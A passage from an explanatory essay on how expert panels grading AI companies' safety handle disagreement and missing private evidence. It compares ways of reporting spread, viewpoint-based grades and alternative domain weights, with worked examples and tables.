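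Seven experts who had read only the public version could all have been confident that the speed-up was well below two. They would have agreed perfectly, and no agreement coefficient would have shown that they lacked the most important evidence. The Safety Index is open to this kind of shared error because it relies mainly on public material. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

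Sometimes even the company doesn't have the evidence. A blog post by ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse after finding an eleven-month gap in a safety filter. Experts who praised that filter during those months would have been wrong, even if they all agreed.

An expert who has evidence the others lack may look mistaken. Suppose six experts give a company's monitoring a B, and a seventh, who has read an internal report, gives it a D. The average falls only from 3.0 to 2.71, a B−. A statistical model that gives less weight to experts who often differ from the rest could reduce the best-informed expert's influence further.

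Private access doesn't end disagreement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so other experts can't check their conclusions. An earlier METR study of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, is easier to use because it states that, except where noted, no removed information was important to its conclusions. Experts on an index panel could similarly tell the publisher whether each grade depends on anything the other experts haven't seen.

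### Three ways to report disagreement

Suppose seven experts grade a company that has no whistleblowing policy and no reported incidents. Four of them count the missing policy against it and give it two Fs and two Ds. The other three give it credit for a clean record, with two Cs and a B. The average is 9 / 7 = 1.29, a D. A publisher could report more than this D in several ways:

| Method | What readers would see | Cost to a reader who wants one grade |
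|---|---|---|
| Spread beside the average | D, with grades from F to B | They get one grade but don't learn why the experts differed |
| A grade for each viewpoint | F if a missing policy counts against the company, C+ if a clean record earns credit | They have to choose a viewpoint |
| Fixed weights with published alternatives | One main grade, and the grades under other weights | They get one grade, but it depends on the publisher's choice of weights |

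The spread of grades is the easiest to publish, but it doesn't distinguish principled disagreement from careless scoring. Grades by viewpoint explain why experts disagree. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before they start, which also prevents a publisher from inventing groups to fit the results. If viewpoints explain the disagreement, experts who share a viewpoint should agree more with each other than with the rest, as they do in this example.

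On a panel of seven, though, some viewpoints would have only one or two supporters. A grade from so few experts would be unreliable, and readers could often guess who gave it. A publisher could limit this method to the few questions that divide the panel most and recruit at least three experts for each side.

It would be useful to publish the overall ranking under alternative domain weights. The Safety Index weights its six domains equally. A reader who cares most about one domain might give it half the weight and each of the others a tenth. The new score would then be 0.6 times the published score plus 0.4 times the domain score. Readers can calculate it only as a range, because the institute publishes domain grades as letters rather than numbers.

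| | Equal weights | Half on current harms | Half on governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.07–1.19 | 1.31–1.47 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.21–1.33 | 0.53–0.81 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 1.20–1.32 | 0.80–0.92 |

Meta's fourth place depends on how the domains are weighted, and a reader who cares mainly about current harms would rank it below both Chinese companies. Anthropic stays first whichever domain gets half the weight, so people who disagree about priorities can still accept that result.

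Fixed weights within a domain would prevent experts from adjusting for something unexpected, such as an unusually serious incident. They also might not remove much disagreement, since differences in weights explained very little of the disagreement in Berg and colleagues' comparison of investment ratings. Even if every expert gave whistleblowing the same weight, some would still fail Mistral for having no policy and others would give it credit for having no reported incidents.
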